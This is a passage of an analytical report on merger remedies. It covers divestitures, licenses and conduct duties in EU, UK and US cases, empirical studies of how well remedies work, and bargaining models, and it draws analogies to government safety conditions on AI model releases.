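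The European Commission expects neither arrangement to be necessary in most cases. If several suitable buyers are likely to come forward, it lets the companies merge first and make the required sale within a fixed period afterward. The Justice Department's 2020 manual was stricter on this point. The Commission favors fix-it-first when the remedy depends on who the buyer is. In the 2006 merger of machinery makers Metso and Aker Kvaerner, for example, only one company had the know-how and the presence in neighboring markets to run the businesses for sale.

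### When a license replaces a sale

Selling a business does not suit every merger, particularly when the merged company might deny its rivals something they need. The European Commission can then accept an access remedy, such as a duty to license a technology or open a network, if it would work at least as well as a sale. Rivals must be likely to use the access, and they need a quick way to enforce it, such as arbitration. The Commission is much more doubtful about simple promises of good behavior. Unless they are effectively monitored, it treats them as "mere declarations of intention" rather than binding obligations.

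Microsoft's purchase of Activision Blizzard tested this approach. In January 2022 Microsoft, which makes the Xbox console, agreed to pay $69 billion for Activision, the publisher of the *Call of Duty* games. Microsoft also had a cloud gaming service, which runs games on remote servers and streams them to the player's screen. Regulators feared that Microsoft would withhold Activision's games from competitors.

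The European Commission cleared Microsoft's purchase of Activision Blizzard in May 2023 after a Phase II investigation. It found that Microsoft had no incentive to withhold Activision's games from Sony's PlayStation, but that it could harm competing cloud services. Microsoft therefore offered two free ten-year licenses. One let players in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) stream the Activision games they owned on any cloud service. The other gave cloud services the rights they needed to offer this. Because the licenses were free, nobody would have to argue about a fair price. Cloud companies told the Commission they were interested in using them.

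The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had prohibited the deal three weeks earlier. It estimated that Microsoft already had 60–70% of cloud gaming worldwide, and it rejected a similar offer of ten-year licenses. The CMA thought the offer did not properly cover services with other business models, such as multigame subscriptions, or providers that wanted to use an operating system other than Windows. It also thought the offer would fix the terms of trade in a young and fast-changing market and require the CMA to supervise them.

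In August 2023 Microsoft proposed a different deal. Before buying Activision, it would transfer the cloud streaming rights outside the European Economic Area to the French publisher Ubisoft, for Activision's existing games and every game Activision released in the next 15 years. This was much closer to a divestiture, because Ubisoft would profit from licensing the games widely. The CMA cleared the new deal on October 13, after Microsoft gave commitments that made the terms of the Ubisoft sale enforceable. Microsoft completed the purchase the same day.

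The FTC sued in December 2022 instead of negotiating a remedy. Its case covered consoles and game subscriptions as well as cloud gaming. A federal judge ruled against it in July 2023, after Microsoft had signed its contracts with competitors such as Nintendo and Nvidia. The FTC lost its appeal in May 2025 and then dropped the case.

The Commission and the CMA disagreed partly because they compared the licenses with different baselines. The Commission used the existing market, in which Activision was not offering its games on cloud services, so a free license was a clear improvement. The CMA expected that, without the merger, Activision would soon have started offering them and negotiated its own terms with each service. By that standard, ten years of terms set by Microsoft could be worse than no merger. Neither baseline was unreasonable, but the Commission's gave less weight to what competition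 might have produced.

The American judge, by contrast, had to decide whether the FTC was likely to prove its case given the contracts Microsoft had already signed, not whether those contracts were the best available protection. A remedy can be enough to defeat a lawsuit without satisfying an authority that has to approve the deal. Nobody yet knows whether European or British regulators predicted the market better, since the European licenses run until 2033.

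The strictest authority with the power to block the deal affected it most. The CMA protects competition in the UK, but the sale to Ubisoft covered the whole world outside the European Economic Area. A developer that wants to offer the same AI model everywhere might likewise build it to satisfy the strictest government, if that government's market is too valuable to leave.

Governments would also have to choose a baseline for judging a model's safeguards. When Anthropic argues that much weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5, it compares the model with what people can already do. An official who instead compared it with a world where no such tool was widely available would see more harm in the same jailbreak and ask for stronger safeguards.

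### New guidance in 2025 and 2026

The CMA has since become more open to conduct remedies. In a press release on its review of remedies, the CMA (2025) said it wanted clearer, more predictable guidance that supported growth and investment. The resulting guidance, the CMA's *Merger remedies* (2025), applies to mergers whose formal first-phase investigation began on or after December 19, 2025. Ashurst, a law firm that took part in the consultation, notes that 17 respondents raised issues but that the final text hardly differed from the draft.

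The CMA no longer presumes that behavioral remedies are unsuitable in the first phase of a review. According to *A more flexible approach*, a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, a remedy at that stage must still be "clear-cut", and the CMA thinks structural remedies are more likely to qualify. This change alone would not have saved Microsoft's original offer, which the CMA rejected in the second phase. The new guidance also explains how a remedy can require companies to deliver the benefits they claim for a merger, an idea that grew out of the CMA's 2024 clearance of the merger between the mobile operators Vodafone and Three.

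The European Commission has changed how it assesses mergers but not its rules on remedies. On December 7, 2026, it adopted new merger guidelines, which apply to mergers that companies notify after January 1, 2027. Naharnet's *EU eases merger rules to help firms take on US, Chinese rivals* (2026) calls this the biggest change to the rulebook in two decades. The guidelines give more weight to long-term gains from innovation, investment, resilience and sustainability, according to *EU åbner for større virksomhedsfusioner for at konkurrere globalt* (2026), a report in the Danish newspaper B.T. Companies can set out such benefits when they notify a merger, according to Haberler's *AB Komisyonu birleşmeler için İnovasyon Kalkanı içeren yeni kılavuzu kabul etti* (2026), a Turkish news report. The Commission can still block harmful deals.

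The Commission had never cleared a merger on the ground that its benefits outweighed its harm, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026). If it starts to do so, some companies will be able to complete their mergers without selling anything as a remedy. VBB's *European Commission issues new draft merger control guidelines launches public consultation* (2026), a law firm's note on the April draft, predicted little change for most mergers but possibly a significant one for the few that would once have needed substantial remedies or failed altogether. It added that much would depend on how the Commission interpreted the guidelines.

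Companies that do need a remedy will probably still have to meet the standards of the 2008 Remedies Notice. The draft guidelines, which the business lobby group ERT (2026) annotated, had no chapter on remedies. The policy timetable for 2024 to 2029 in the European Commission's *Antitrust Mergers State Aid Digital Markets Act Foreign Subsidies* (2026) does not include a revision of the notice either. The Commission has also been skeptical of promises to invest like those the CMA accepted from Vodafone and Three, according to JD Supra's *Back On Track*. The CMA may therefore accept such a promise as a remedy while the Commission still asks for a divestiture.

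## How well merger remedies have worked

When merging companies have sold a whole, working business to a competitor, the sale has usually preserved competition. Sales of selected assets have failed more often. There is less evidence on remedies that impose continuing duties, and it is less favorable. This matters for AI because most conditions on releasing a model would be continuing duties.

The worst results date from before companies had to notify the US agencies of a merger and wait to complete it. The agencies often learned of a merger after it had closed and then had to sue to undo it. The economist Kenneth Elzinga examined 39 orders from that period and found that 35 had failed to establish an independent competitor in good time. In a later study, R. Rogowsky rated more than 80% of 104 orders from 1969 to 1980 as unsuccessful. In both studies, the sale came on average more than five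 years after the merger, when there might be little left to sell.

Davidson and Licker (1999) recount this history in *A Study of the Commission's Divestiture Process* and then report the results of the FTC's orders once the waiting period was in force. Companies made a sale under all 35 orders in the sample, and most of the buyers became real competitors.

### Three reviews by the agencies

Until the mid-1990s the FTC did not know how its remedies turned out. Its records of a divestiture ended with the sale, and buyers had no duty to report what happened next. Davidson and Licker, who worked at the agency, covered orders from fiscal years 1990 to 1994. FTC staff interviewed 37 of the 50 buyers under these orders and eight of the sellers. They counted a sale as a success if the buyer started operating in the right market fairly quickly and could compete there. By that test 28 of the 37 sales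 succeeded, or about three-quarters. Ordinary acquisitions have a similar success rate, with about a third disappointing the buyer, according to one study that Davidson and Licker cite.

The FTC (2017) later reviewed 89 orders from 2006 through 2012, which affected 400 markets. It studied 50 of the orders in depth, interviewing nearly 200 businesses and collecting sales data from almost as many. It used a stricter test this time, counting an order as a success if competition stayed at its premerger level or returned to it within two or three years, and as a "qualified success" if that took longer. More than 80% of the 50 orders were successes or qualified successes.

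The staff used simpler tests for the other 39 orders. Fifteen concerned local businesses such as supermarkets and funeral homes. Of the 43 businesses sold under those orders, 39 were still in the market, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Paul Weiss Discusses an FTC Study on Merger Remedies* (2017). The remaining 24 orders concerned drugs, and about 75% of the divested drugs already on the market succeeded under their new owners.

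European Commission staff did their own review, *Merger Remedies Study* (Kopke, Kraak and colleagues, 2005), based on 145 interviews. It covered 96 remedies from 40 decisions made between 1996 and 2000. The staff left out 11 remedies that later events had made unnecessary and asked whether each of the other 85 had achieved its aim three to five years after the decision.

| Study | What the staff examined | Test of success | Result |
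|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Licker | 37 sales, from orders of 1990–1994 | The buyer operates in the market and can compete | 76% succeeded |
| FTC, in-depth part | 50 orders, 2006–2012 | Competition stays at or returns to its premerger level | More than 80% succeeded, some of them slowly |
| Kopke and colleagues | 85 remedies, 1996–2000 | The remedy clearly achieved its competition aim | 57% effective, 24% partly effective, 7% ineffective, 12% unclear |

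European remedies were not necessarily worse than American ones, because the tests differ, and the European results depend heavily on the test. Three to five years after the sale, 94% of the divested businesses were still operating, and 88% of the buyers who answered said they would buy again. But only about 60% of the sales had clearly done what the Commission wanted. Among the divested businesses for which Kopke and colleagues had figures, 48% had lost market share or disappeared, while 18% had gained share. In 57% of the cases that allowed a comparison, the business the merged company kept had done better than the one it sold.

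In the supermarket merger, a new grocer could keep all 40 stores open and be satisfied with the purchase, but still lose so many customers that the merged chain could raise its prices. The remedy would still count as a success in a survey that measured whether the stores stayed open.

The European results also support the Commission's practice of accepting only clear-cut remedies in Phase I. Its staff rated 28 of 45 Phase I remedies effective, compared with 20 of 40 from Phase II, probably because Phase II cases were more complicated. Investors also seem to have distinguished between the phases. *EU Merger Remedies*, a statistical study, uses the share prices of the merging companies' rivals. If a merger will push prices up, rivals can charge more too, and their shares should rise. In Phase I cases these gains shrank when the Commission announced a remedy, so investors apparently expected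 the remedy to work.

All three of the agencies' reviews share a weakness, because staff were judging their own agency's decisions and relied largely on interviews. The companies they interviewed also had reasons to be tactful. For example, a buyer may not want to admit making a bad purchase.

### Why whole businesses did better

In the 1999 FTC study, 19 of 22 sales of continuing businesses succeeded, compared with nine of 15 sales of selected assets. With so few sales, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favor of continuing businesses about 8% of the time, even if the type of sale made no difference. But the 2017 review found the same pattern. Every sale of a continuing business that it studied in depth succeeded, compared with about 70% of sales of selected assets.

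A continuing business comes with customers, staff and suppliers, so the buyer can start selling the day after it takes over. A buyer of selected assets might get a patent, a brand name and a few machines. It has to find everything else, and may need approval from customers or regulators before it sells anything. In the meantime, the merged company can take the customers.

The buyer of selected assets also knows less than the seller about what it needs. The interviews showed that buyers did accept inadequate packages, although FTC staff had assumed they would refuse them and had treated a signed contract as evidence that the package was good enough. Even large multinational companies overlooked basic facts about the businesses they were entering. Some buyers gave up protections the order was meant to provide, because they thought they were getting a bargain and feared that the seller would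 choose another buyer if they haggled.

Remedies that required a merging company to sell its share of a joint venture had the best results in Europe, which fits this explanation. The buyer was often the other partner, which already knew the business. Ten of 13 such remedies were effective, compared with 36 of 64 other sales.

Limited packages often leave the buyer dependent on the seller for parts or technical help, and the seller has little reason to provide them well. After a forced sale, the seller loses customers if the buyer succeeds, whereas in an ordinary license it would earn royalties. One buyer told Davidson and Licker that the seller met its duty to provide technical help by sending an employee who had never worked with the equipment. Another relied on the seller to make its product until it could do so itself, and almost immediately the seller's production line broke down for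 longer than it ever had before. The buyer suspected this was deliberate. The staff found no conclusive proof that any company had broken an order, but most sellers did what the order required "and little more".

Nineteen of the 37 buyers kept a tie of this kind with the seller. The tie prevented six of them from competing effectively and harmed seven more, but it was essential to the success of the other six. So an agency cannot simply forbid such ties. In a recent example, Keysight may need its access to Ansys technology after the Synopsys merger.

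### What happened to prices

Remedies are supposed to keep mergers from raising prices, but none of the three reviews was designed to measure whether they did. John Kwoka, an economist at Northeastern University, averaged the results of studies that had estimated how individual mergers affected prices in his book *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*. By his calculation, prices rose by an average of 7.05% after mergers allowed with divestitures and 16.03% after mergers allowed with conduct remedies. He concluded that neither kind of remedy had been especially effective and that conduct remedies were "by far the weaker of the two".

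Two economists at the FTC, Vita and Osinski, disputed this in *John Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*. They first objected to the sample. The 7.05% came from six cases and the 16.03% from four. Some of the cases in the book dated from the 1970s, and some were airline or railroad mergers that other federal agencies had reviewed. In three of the ten remedy cases, the underlying study had not tested the effect of the remedy.

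They also objected to the way Kwoka averaged the results. Reviews of this kind usually give more weight to more precise estimates. Each estimate is weighted by 1 divided by the square of its standard error, which measures how imprecise it is. Suppose one study finds that a merger raised prices by 10%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and another finds a rise of 2%, with a standard error of 1 point. The simple average is 6%. The weights are 1/25 and 1, so the weighted average is (0.04 × 10 + 1 × 2) ÷ 1.04, or about 2.3%. This weighting is appropriate if the two mergers had the same underlying effect.

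The most serious objection was that Kwoka gave no standard errors for his averages, so a reader cannot tell whether an average rise of 7% reflects a real effect of the mergers or random variation in a few estimates.

In a reply with the same title as the book, *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, Kwoka (2017) defended the older cases and argued that the standard weighting was not feasible for studies of this kind, which often contain many estimates for one merger. He admitted that one case did not belong among the divestitures. Removing it lowered the average price rise from 7.0% to 5.6%, which he said was "still quite different from zero". In *Kwoka’s Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, Vita (2018) answered that a textbook Kwoka relied on recommends the standard weighting. He added that, without a standard error, nobody could know whether 5.6% differed from zero.

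Vita and Osinski had an interest in defending the FTC, but they are right that seven usable cases are too few to show that merger remedies generally fail. It would be equally wrong to conclude from them that remedies generally work. Better weighting would not solve this, because the mergers differed too much to estimate a typical effect from so few.

The comparison between divestitures and conduct remedies is also limited because authorities do not assign remedies at random. If they used conduct remedies for mergers where no clean sale was available, prices might have risen more after those mergers whatever the remedy. Kwoka's 16% figure is therefore weak evidence that conduct remedies caused worse results, although it gives no reason to trust them.

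When the agencies' leaders under President Biden turned against settlements, the American Action Forum's *Despite Success, Merger Remedies Face Increased Skepticism at Antitrust Agencies* cited the FTC's 2017 results to defend divestitures. Those results cover orders only through 2012, so they leave out the two best-known failed divestitures of the following decade.

### Haggen and the Albertsons stores

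In January 2015 the FTC allowed the supermarket chain Albertsons to merge with Safeway if the companies sold 168 stores. Haggen, a chain with 18 stores in Washington and Oregon, agreed to buy 146 of them. Many were in California, Nevada and Arizona, where Haggen had never operated. It filed for bankruptcy that September, and Albertsons bought many of the stores back.

These were working supermarkets with customers and staff, so the sale looked like the kind that usually succeeds. But a chain also needs warehouses, purchasing staff, pricing systems and a name that shoppers recognize. Haggen had these for 18 stores in the Northwest, and within a few months it had to provide them for more than 160 across five states, mostly in places where shoppers did not know it. This rapid growth was probably part of the problem, and not just Haggen's small size, since small buyers in the 1999 study had done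 at least as well as large ones.

Haggen sued Albertsons for more than $1 billion, alleging among other things that Albertsons had given it misleading price information, and settled for $5.75 million. The settlement did not establish who was right, but Albertsons, like any seller in a forced sale, had a reason to prefer a weak buyer.

The FTC knew who the buyer was when it accepted the settlement, so even an upfront buyer may be unable to run what it buys.

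### Dish and the fourth mobile network

The merger of T-Mobile and Sprint would reduce the number of national mobile networks in the United States from four to three. In its 2019 settlement, the Justice Department tried to create a fourth. Dish, a satellite television company, would buy Sprint's prepaid business, including the Boost Mobile brand and about nine million customers. Dish could use T-Mobile's network for seven years while it built its own.

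Dish therefore began by depending on the company it was supposed to challenge. It soon complained that T-Mobile was shutting down an old Sprint network sooner than Dish had expected, while many Boost customers' phones still used it. T-Mobile replied that Dish had been given plenty of time to move those customers to newer phones. In 2021 the Justice Department wrote to both companies that it had grave concerns about the shutdown. By the end of 2024 Dish's mobile business had about seven million customers.

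Dish built a network that reached 70% of the population by June 2023, as it had promised regulators, but it did not attract enough customers. In 2025 federal regulators questioned whether its parent company, EchoStar, was using its radio spectrum properly. EchoStar agreed to sell much of that spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX for about $40 billion, and Boost came to rely on other companies' networks. The country again had only three national carriers running their own networks, the outcome the settlement was meant to avoid.

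T-Mobile was one of several causes. Building a national network is extremely expensive, Dish's television business was shrinking, and pressure from regulators hastened the sale. Still, the settlement depended on an inexperienced company succeeding at a difficult task while relying on a competitor for years. The 1999 study had already identified both risks.

### Live Nation and Ticketmaster

In 2010 the Justice Department allowed Live Nation, the country's largest concert promoter, to merge with Ticketmaster, its largest ticket seller. The companies had to sell one ticketing business and license Ticketmaster's software to a competitor. For ten years they also had to follow rules of conduct, such as a ban on Live Nation withholding concerts from a venue to punish it for choosing another ticket seller.

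It is hard to tell whether a company is obeying a rule like this. Suppose an arena drops Ticketmaster and gets 12 Live Nation concerts the next year instead of 20. Live Nation might have punished the arena, or fewer bands might have wanted to play there. The arena may prefer not to complain, because it still needs the 12 concerts.

In 2019 the Justice Department alleged that Live Nation had repeatedly violated the terms of its merger decree. The parties settled by extending the decree to the end of 2025, adding an outside monitor and setting a penalty of $1 million for each violation. In May 2024, while the decree was still in force, the department and a group of states sued to break the company up.

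The department then settled in the middle of the 2026 trial and let Live Nation keep Ticketmaster. The states that continued the case won a jury verdict against the company in April (Common Dreams, *'Decades in the Making'*, 2026). The department told the judge that its settlement would free artists and venues much sooner than anything the states could obtain through their victory (Law360, *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*). Attorneys general from both parties, who want a breakup, doubted that the settlement was in the public interest and asked to see details of the negotiations (Law360, *AGs Have 'Significant Concerns' With DOJ's Live Nation Deal*). Independent venues and competitors urged the judge to reject the settlement, arguing that it would tighten Live Nation's hold on live music (Houghton, *NIVA, Rivals Slam Live Nation's DOJ Settlement*, 2026).

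The case was still open in late November, when *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026) listed the settlement and the states' breakup trial among the matters facing the company in 2027. A court may have to decide whether to separate the two companies 17 years after they merged. The department's argument about speed has some force after so long a delay, but the department is asking the judge to accept a settlement with a company it has already accused of breaking an earlier one.

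### What the record suggests for AI conditions

Beyond Live Nation, there is little evidence on how well continuing duties work. Kopke and colleagues could assess five duties to grant access, and found two effective, two partly effective and one ineffective. Kwoka had only four conduct cases to draw on. The FTC's 2017 review was more favorable. It examined a few remedies for mergers between companies at different stages of a supply chain, where conduct duties are more common, and all of them succeeded.

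The best recent evidence comes from outside merger control. Researchers working for the European Commission built a dataset of its decisions from 2003 to 2022 against anticompetitive conduct other than cartels, as they explain in Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been Under Regulation 1/2003* (2025). The dataset covers 108 decisions, 63 of them with remedies, according to slides by the economic consultancy NERA. In the 12 cases the researchers studied closely, companies had not fully carried out a third of the remedies, and fewer than half were fully effective, according to MLex's *Study of EU antitrust remedies highlights shortcomings, calls for bolder approach* (2025). The researchers recommended making structural remedies easier to impose and using monitoring trustees more regularly. Twelve selected cases cannot give a reliable failure rate, but the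 results are consistent with most of the merger evidence.

Nobody can convert these figures into the chance that a condition on an AI model would fail. Merger remedies often require a company to help a competitor take its customers, whereas a safety filter doesn't, and a developer has its own reasons to want one, since a disaster involving its model could ruin it. Conditions on AI models may fail less often than merger remedies for this reason. But filters cost money to run and sometimes block harmless requests, which annoys paying customers, while much of the harm from misuse would fall on other people. A developer might therefore do what FTC staff saw most sellers do, which is to meet the wording of the condition and do little more.

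The European figures also suggest that a government should measure how often dangerous requests get past a model's filter, not only whether the filter was running. A filter could run all year without working well, just as the finding that 94% of divested businesses were still operating does not show that the remedies preserved competition. Testers can attack the same model with its filter on and off, and repeat the test a month later, which gives officials an advantage over merger authorities, who cannot repeat a merger without the remedy to see what would have happened.

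Conditions can also remain in force after they stop being useful. Half of the ten access duties in the European study proved unnecessary, mostly because online markets had changed quickly. A filter that stops a model from finding software flaws may protect nobody once anyone can download an equally capable model without the filter. The Justice Department set ten-year conditions for Live Nation. If a government did the same for AI models, many of the conditions would probably stop being useful long before they expired.

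The strongest finding in the merger record is that remedies worked much better once agencies could secure them before the companies merged. For AI, this favors having a developer finish as much of the required work as possible before release. If testers find a serious jailbreak, the developer can fix it and let them try again before the launch. A promise to fix it within 60 days would be easier to obtain, but people could use the jailbreak in the meantime, and officials would have to keep checking whether the developer had kept its word.

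## Bargaining power and the terms that result

Before a merger closes, how much the companies will concede depends on what they expect to happen if the talks fail. The two supermarket chains might give up 40 stores to avoid a trial they could lose. If they were sure of winning quickly and cheaply, they would give up nothing, however much shoppers in those 40 towns would suffer.

### The most a company will accept

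Suppose a merger is worth V to the companies, and there is a chance p that the authority would succeed in blocking it. Delay and litigation would cost the companies D, whether they won or lost. If they accept a remedy that costs them C, they keep V − C. If they fight, they can expect (1 − p)V − D. They do at least as well by accepting as by fighting if

C ≤ pV + D

For a merger worth $1,000 million, with p = 0.4 and D = $100 million, the ceiling is 0.4 × 1,000 + 100, or $500 million. Fighting would leave the companies with an expected 600 − 100, or $500 million, the same as accepting a $500 million remedy. They could also abandon the merger, so they would never accept a remedy that cost more than V. The formula assumes that they care only about the average result. Companies that dread losing the whole deal might pay more.

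The harm to the public does not appear in this formula. An authority in this position could extract concessions that cost the companies $500 million even if the merger would cost shoppers only $50 million. But if the merger would do $2 billion of harm and a full remedy would cost the companies $700 million, they would rather go to court.

The authority also has to compare settling with going to court. Suppose the merger would do $200 million of harm and the authority has the same 40% chance of blocking it. Going to court leaves an expected harm of $120 million, plus the cost of the trial. A settlement that removes only half the harm would leave $100 million, which is better, but Ferguson's test for FTC settlements would rule it out.

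### When a developer may release without consent

A US developer can normally release a frontier model without the government's consent, so p is near zero and the ceiling falls to D. If the government cannot delay the release either, D is also close to zero. The developer would then agree only to safeguards it wanted anyway or that cost very little.

The power to delay a release can be enough to change this. Suppose a model will earn $1,000 million, spread evenly over the 200 days before competitors catch up. Holding it back for 60 days would cost the developer $300 million. To avoid the delay, the developer would accept a condition costing up to that amount, even if it were certain to win in court afterwards. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic rested on doubtful legal authority, but it cut off customers' access to both models the same day, so Anthropic had good reason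 to negotiate, whatever it thought of the law.

Without the power to block or delay a release, the government has to rely on other consequences to deter a developer from refusing its conditions. One is damage to the developer's reputation. A bank might hesitate to use a model if government testers had asked for a safeguard and the developer had refused. But the bank may not hear about the refusal if the talks are confidential.

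Government contracts can matter more. If a developer expects to earn $300 million from federal work, and refusing would cut its chance of getting that work by a third, refusing has an expected cost of $100 million. A developer that sells nothing to the government does not face this cost.

Liability also gives developers some reason to accept safeguards, because a developer that rejected one might later have to explain its decision to a court. But victims would have to trace their injuries to the model, and a company cannot pay out more than it has, so liability is weakest as a deterrent against the largest disasters.

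Together these pressures may persuade a developer to accept a condition that is easy to meet, such as early access for testers. They probably would not persuade it to postpone a launch for months or remove a profitable feature. OpenAI did limit its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it may not have regarded p as zero.

### What the companies know and the authority does not

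The inequality gives the most that companies would concede, but they will try to concede less, and they know more about their business than the authority does. *Bargaining over Remedies in Merger Regulation* (Lyons and Medvedev, 2007) models how companies use this advantage in Europe, where they propose the remedies and the Commission accepts or rejects them.

Suppose the companies could keep 70% of the assets they are buying without harming competition. They know this figure, but the authority has only an estimate from its short first investigation, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 60% and 80%. The authority accepts an offer if the companies ask to keep less than its estimate. Otherwise it opens an in-depth investigation, which reveals the true figure. The companies then keep 70% but pay the costs of the investigation.

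In Lyons and Medvedev's model, the best first offer is the true share, plus half the authority's margin of error (here 10 percentage points), minus half the cost of the second investigation. That cost is measured as a share of the profit the companies would make if they kept everything. Once it reaches three times the margin of error, the companies make an offer that the authority is sure to accept.

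| Cost of the in-depth investigation | Share the companies offer to keep | Chance of acceptance | The offer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of profit | 74% | 30% | Too weak |
| 10% | 70% | 50% | Right |
| 20% | 65% | 75% | Stronger than necessary |
| 30% or more | 60% | 100% | Stronger still |

When a full investigation is cheap for the companies, they bluff by offering too little. If the authority's estimate is too generous, they keep assets they should have sold, and if not, they lose little. When an investigation is expensive, they give up more than they need to, even though they know more than the authority. An investigation usually costs a smaller share of the profit in a large merger, so the model predicts weaker first offers in the biggest cases. It also predicts that companies will always offer too much if there is only one round of offers and a rejection ends the deal.

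Few of these negotiations end in prohibition. Lyons and Medvedev count 219 mergers in which the European Commission accepted remedies between September 1990 and the end of 2006, and 19 that it prohibited. Garrod, Lyons and Medvedev tested a model of this kind on European data in *An Econometric Test of Bargaining Theory*. Their results support the idea that delay costs and uncertainty about the authority's findings affect when the two sides agree. The harmfulness of the merger did not systematically explain the delays.

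The model assumes that the companies know exactly which remedy would work. An AI developer may not know how dangerous its system is, and people may find an unexpected jailbreak after launch, so even an honest offer could be too weak.

The buyer of divested assets also may not want them to compete hard. The 1999 FTC study attributed weak packages largely to buyers' ignorance and lack of bargaining power. Farrell (2003), in *Negotiation and Merger Remedies*, argues that a well-informed buyer might willingly accept a weak package. Suppose the merged supermarket chain could sell its 40 stores with or without their best managers. Without the managers, the buyer would earn $10 million less, but the chain would lose $25 million less to competition. If the chain leaves the managers out and cuts the price by $15 million, both companies gain at shoppers' expense.

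Farrell concedes that divestitures often seem to turn out better than this argument implies. Once the price is fixed, the buyer's interest changes, and it wants the best stores it can get. But it also has a reason to ask for everything, so an authority cannot simply take its advice then either.

Farrell also asks what an authority's staff should aim for when the companies are already fighting for their own profits. Suppose one remedy would give consumers $10 million and the companies $60 million, while another would give consumers $50 million and the companies $30 million. The second has the larger total gain, $80 million against $70 million. In Farrell's simplest model, two equally strong sides choose the remedy with the highest sum of their two goals. If the staff pursue the total gain, the companies' profits count twice, and the two sides choose the first remedy because its sum is $130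 million against $110 million. If the staff pursue only consumers' gains, the two sides choose the second remedy because its sum is $80 million against $70 million.

So even a government that cares equally about consumers and companies might do better with negotiators who speak only for consumers. Farrell calls the model oversimplified, and its result depends on how each side's goals are measured. But the basic point also applies to AI, since a developer will argue for the commercial value of its AI system without help, and officials who also argue for that value may give it too much weight.

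### Companies that take their own remedy to court

Companies can improve their bargaining position by "litigating the fix", which means defending the merger in court with a remedy that the authority has not accepted. In the earlier example, fighting was worth $500 million. Suppose the companies sell some assets at a cost of $150 million, which cuts their chance of losing from 40% to 10%. Fighting is now worth 0.9 × (1,000 − 150) − 100, or $665 million, so the most they would concede in a settlement falls from $500 million to $335 million.

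Kroger agreed in October 2022 to buy Albertsons for about $24.6 billion. The two supermarket chains chose C&S, a grocery wholesaler, to buy some of their stores. After the FTC and several states sued in February 2024, the companies revised the sale to include 579 stores (96 from Kroger and 483 from Albertsons), six distribution centers and a dairy plant. C&S would own some of the store names and license others.

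C&S had about two dozen supermarkets of its own, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon's *Opinion & Order* (2024). It had bought about 220 stores between 2001 and 2003 and sold about 190 of them by 2005. That year it bought 105 more, and about 50 of those had closed by 2006. In 2012 it sold all but three of its remaining stores.

Judge Adrienne Nelson blocked the merger with a preliminary injunction in December 2024. She found the divestiture too small for C&S to compete adequately with the merged company and also faulted its structure, according to DeLuca and Watrous's *No Deal (Yet)*. Albertsons then ended the agreement, according to the law firm Katten's briefing *Albertsons Ruling Provides Lessons for Merger Remedy Divestitures*. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said the ruling vindicated the agency's refusal to accept the sale (MLex, *Kroger ruling vindicates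 US FTC opposition to divestiture, Chair Khan says*, 2025).

Less than a year later, the FTC lost a similar dispute. GTCR, a private equity firm with a majority stake in Biocoat, agreed in May 2024 to buy Biocoat's competitor Surmodics for about $627 million. Biocoat and Surmodics both make coatings that help devices such as catheters slide through the body. The FTC sued in March 2025. In July, GTCR signed a contract to sell part of Biocoat to Integer, a medical device manufacturer with 11,000 employees. Integer had applied such coatings for more than 20 years but had never sold them.

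According to the *Transcript of Telephonic Proceedings* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, Integer would get two lines of coatings, a factory, the Biocoat brand and 11 employees, including a chemist who had helped invent some of the coatings. It would pay about $8 million up front and another $7 million if it had a full coatings business running after a year. The second payment gave GTCR some incentive to help its new competitor, which sellers in forced sales usually lack.

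The FTC objected that the package left out important assets and staff, and that Integer had failed to develop its own coatings, according to JD Supra's *Trump Administration FTC’s First Merger Challenge Fails as Court Accepts Parties’ “Fix”*. Judge Jeffrey Cummings urged both sides to settle, but they could not agree. In November 2025 he ruled that the sale resolved the competition concerns and refused to stop the merger. The FTC did not appeal and dropped its administrative case, according to Weil's *FTC Picks a Fight with the Fix and Loses*.

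Integer was probably a better buyer than C&S. It did not have C&S's record of failure, and it was taking over a few related products, while C&S would have taken over hundreds of stores from two chains. The cases differed in more than the remedy, because Cummings also measured market shares by the new business each company had won rather than by its past sales. On that measure, and with the divestiture included, the merger fell below the level of concentration at which courts presume harm, according to Paul, Weiss' *FTC Loses Challenge to GTCR's Acquisition of Surmodics*.

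A court can protect companies from an authority that asks for too much, but only if they can wait for a ruling. GTCR got its ruling almost 18 months after it agreed to buy Surmodics. If a future law required the government to go to court to block an AI model, as one draft bill proposes, a developer could ask the judge to approve safeguards that officials had rejected, but the model might be out of date by the time the developer won.

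### Influence over a settlement: HPE and Juniper

In the Justice Department's case against Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), the company got better terms by going to the superiors of the officials it was negotiating with. The department therefore did not act as the single negotiator with one aim that has been assumed so far.

HPE agreed in January 2024 to buy Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies were the second- and third-largest suppliers of wireless networks for large organizations in the United States, behind Cisco. The department sued to stop the merger in January 2025. HPE hired three outside advisers with connections to the new administration and offered to license some of Juniper's software to a competitor. The department's antitrust staff wanted HPE to sell Juniper's whole wireless business and rejected the license as inadequate.

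In June, HPE added an offer to sell Instant On, its business for smaller customers, which had about 0.1% of the market described in the complaint. The staff rejected that too. HPE then appealed to the department's senior leadership, including Stanley Woodward, the acting associate attorney general at the time. On June 27, less than two weeks before the trial was due to start, the two sides filed a settlement based on the sale of Instant On and the software license. The department later fired two deputies in the antitrust division, Roger Alford and William Rinner, for what it called insubordination. Alford says it fired them for objecting to the settlement.

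Most of these details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026). Twelve states and the District of Columbia joined the court's Tunney Act review of the settlement, obtained documents and questioned witnesses. Alford testified that his superior, Gail Slater, told him one of HPE's advisers had threatened to destroy her job if she did not approve the settlement. HPE drafted the department's impact statement. According to Rinner, the department's only significant change was to remove a promise not to raise prices.

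HPE gave the judge a different account of the talks. It said an antitrust division official had seemed to agree to a settlement in April, but that the staff then changed course and ignored the merger's benefits for national security. It also said it could not separate the wireless business from the rest of the company, a claim the states did not seriously contest. The department said Woodward had discussed the case with the antitrust division in June. HPE and the department both defended the remedy as a way for a new competitor to enter the market.

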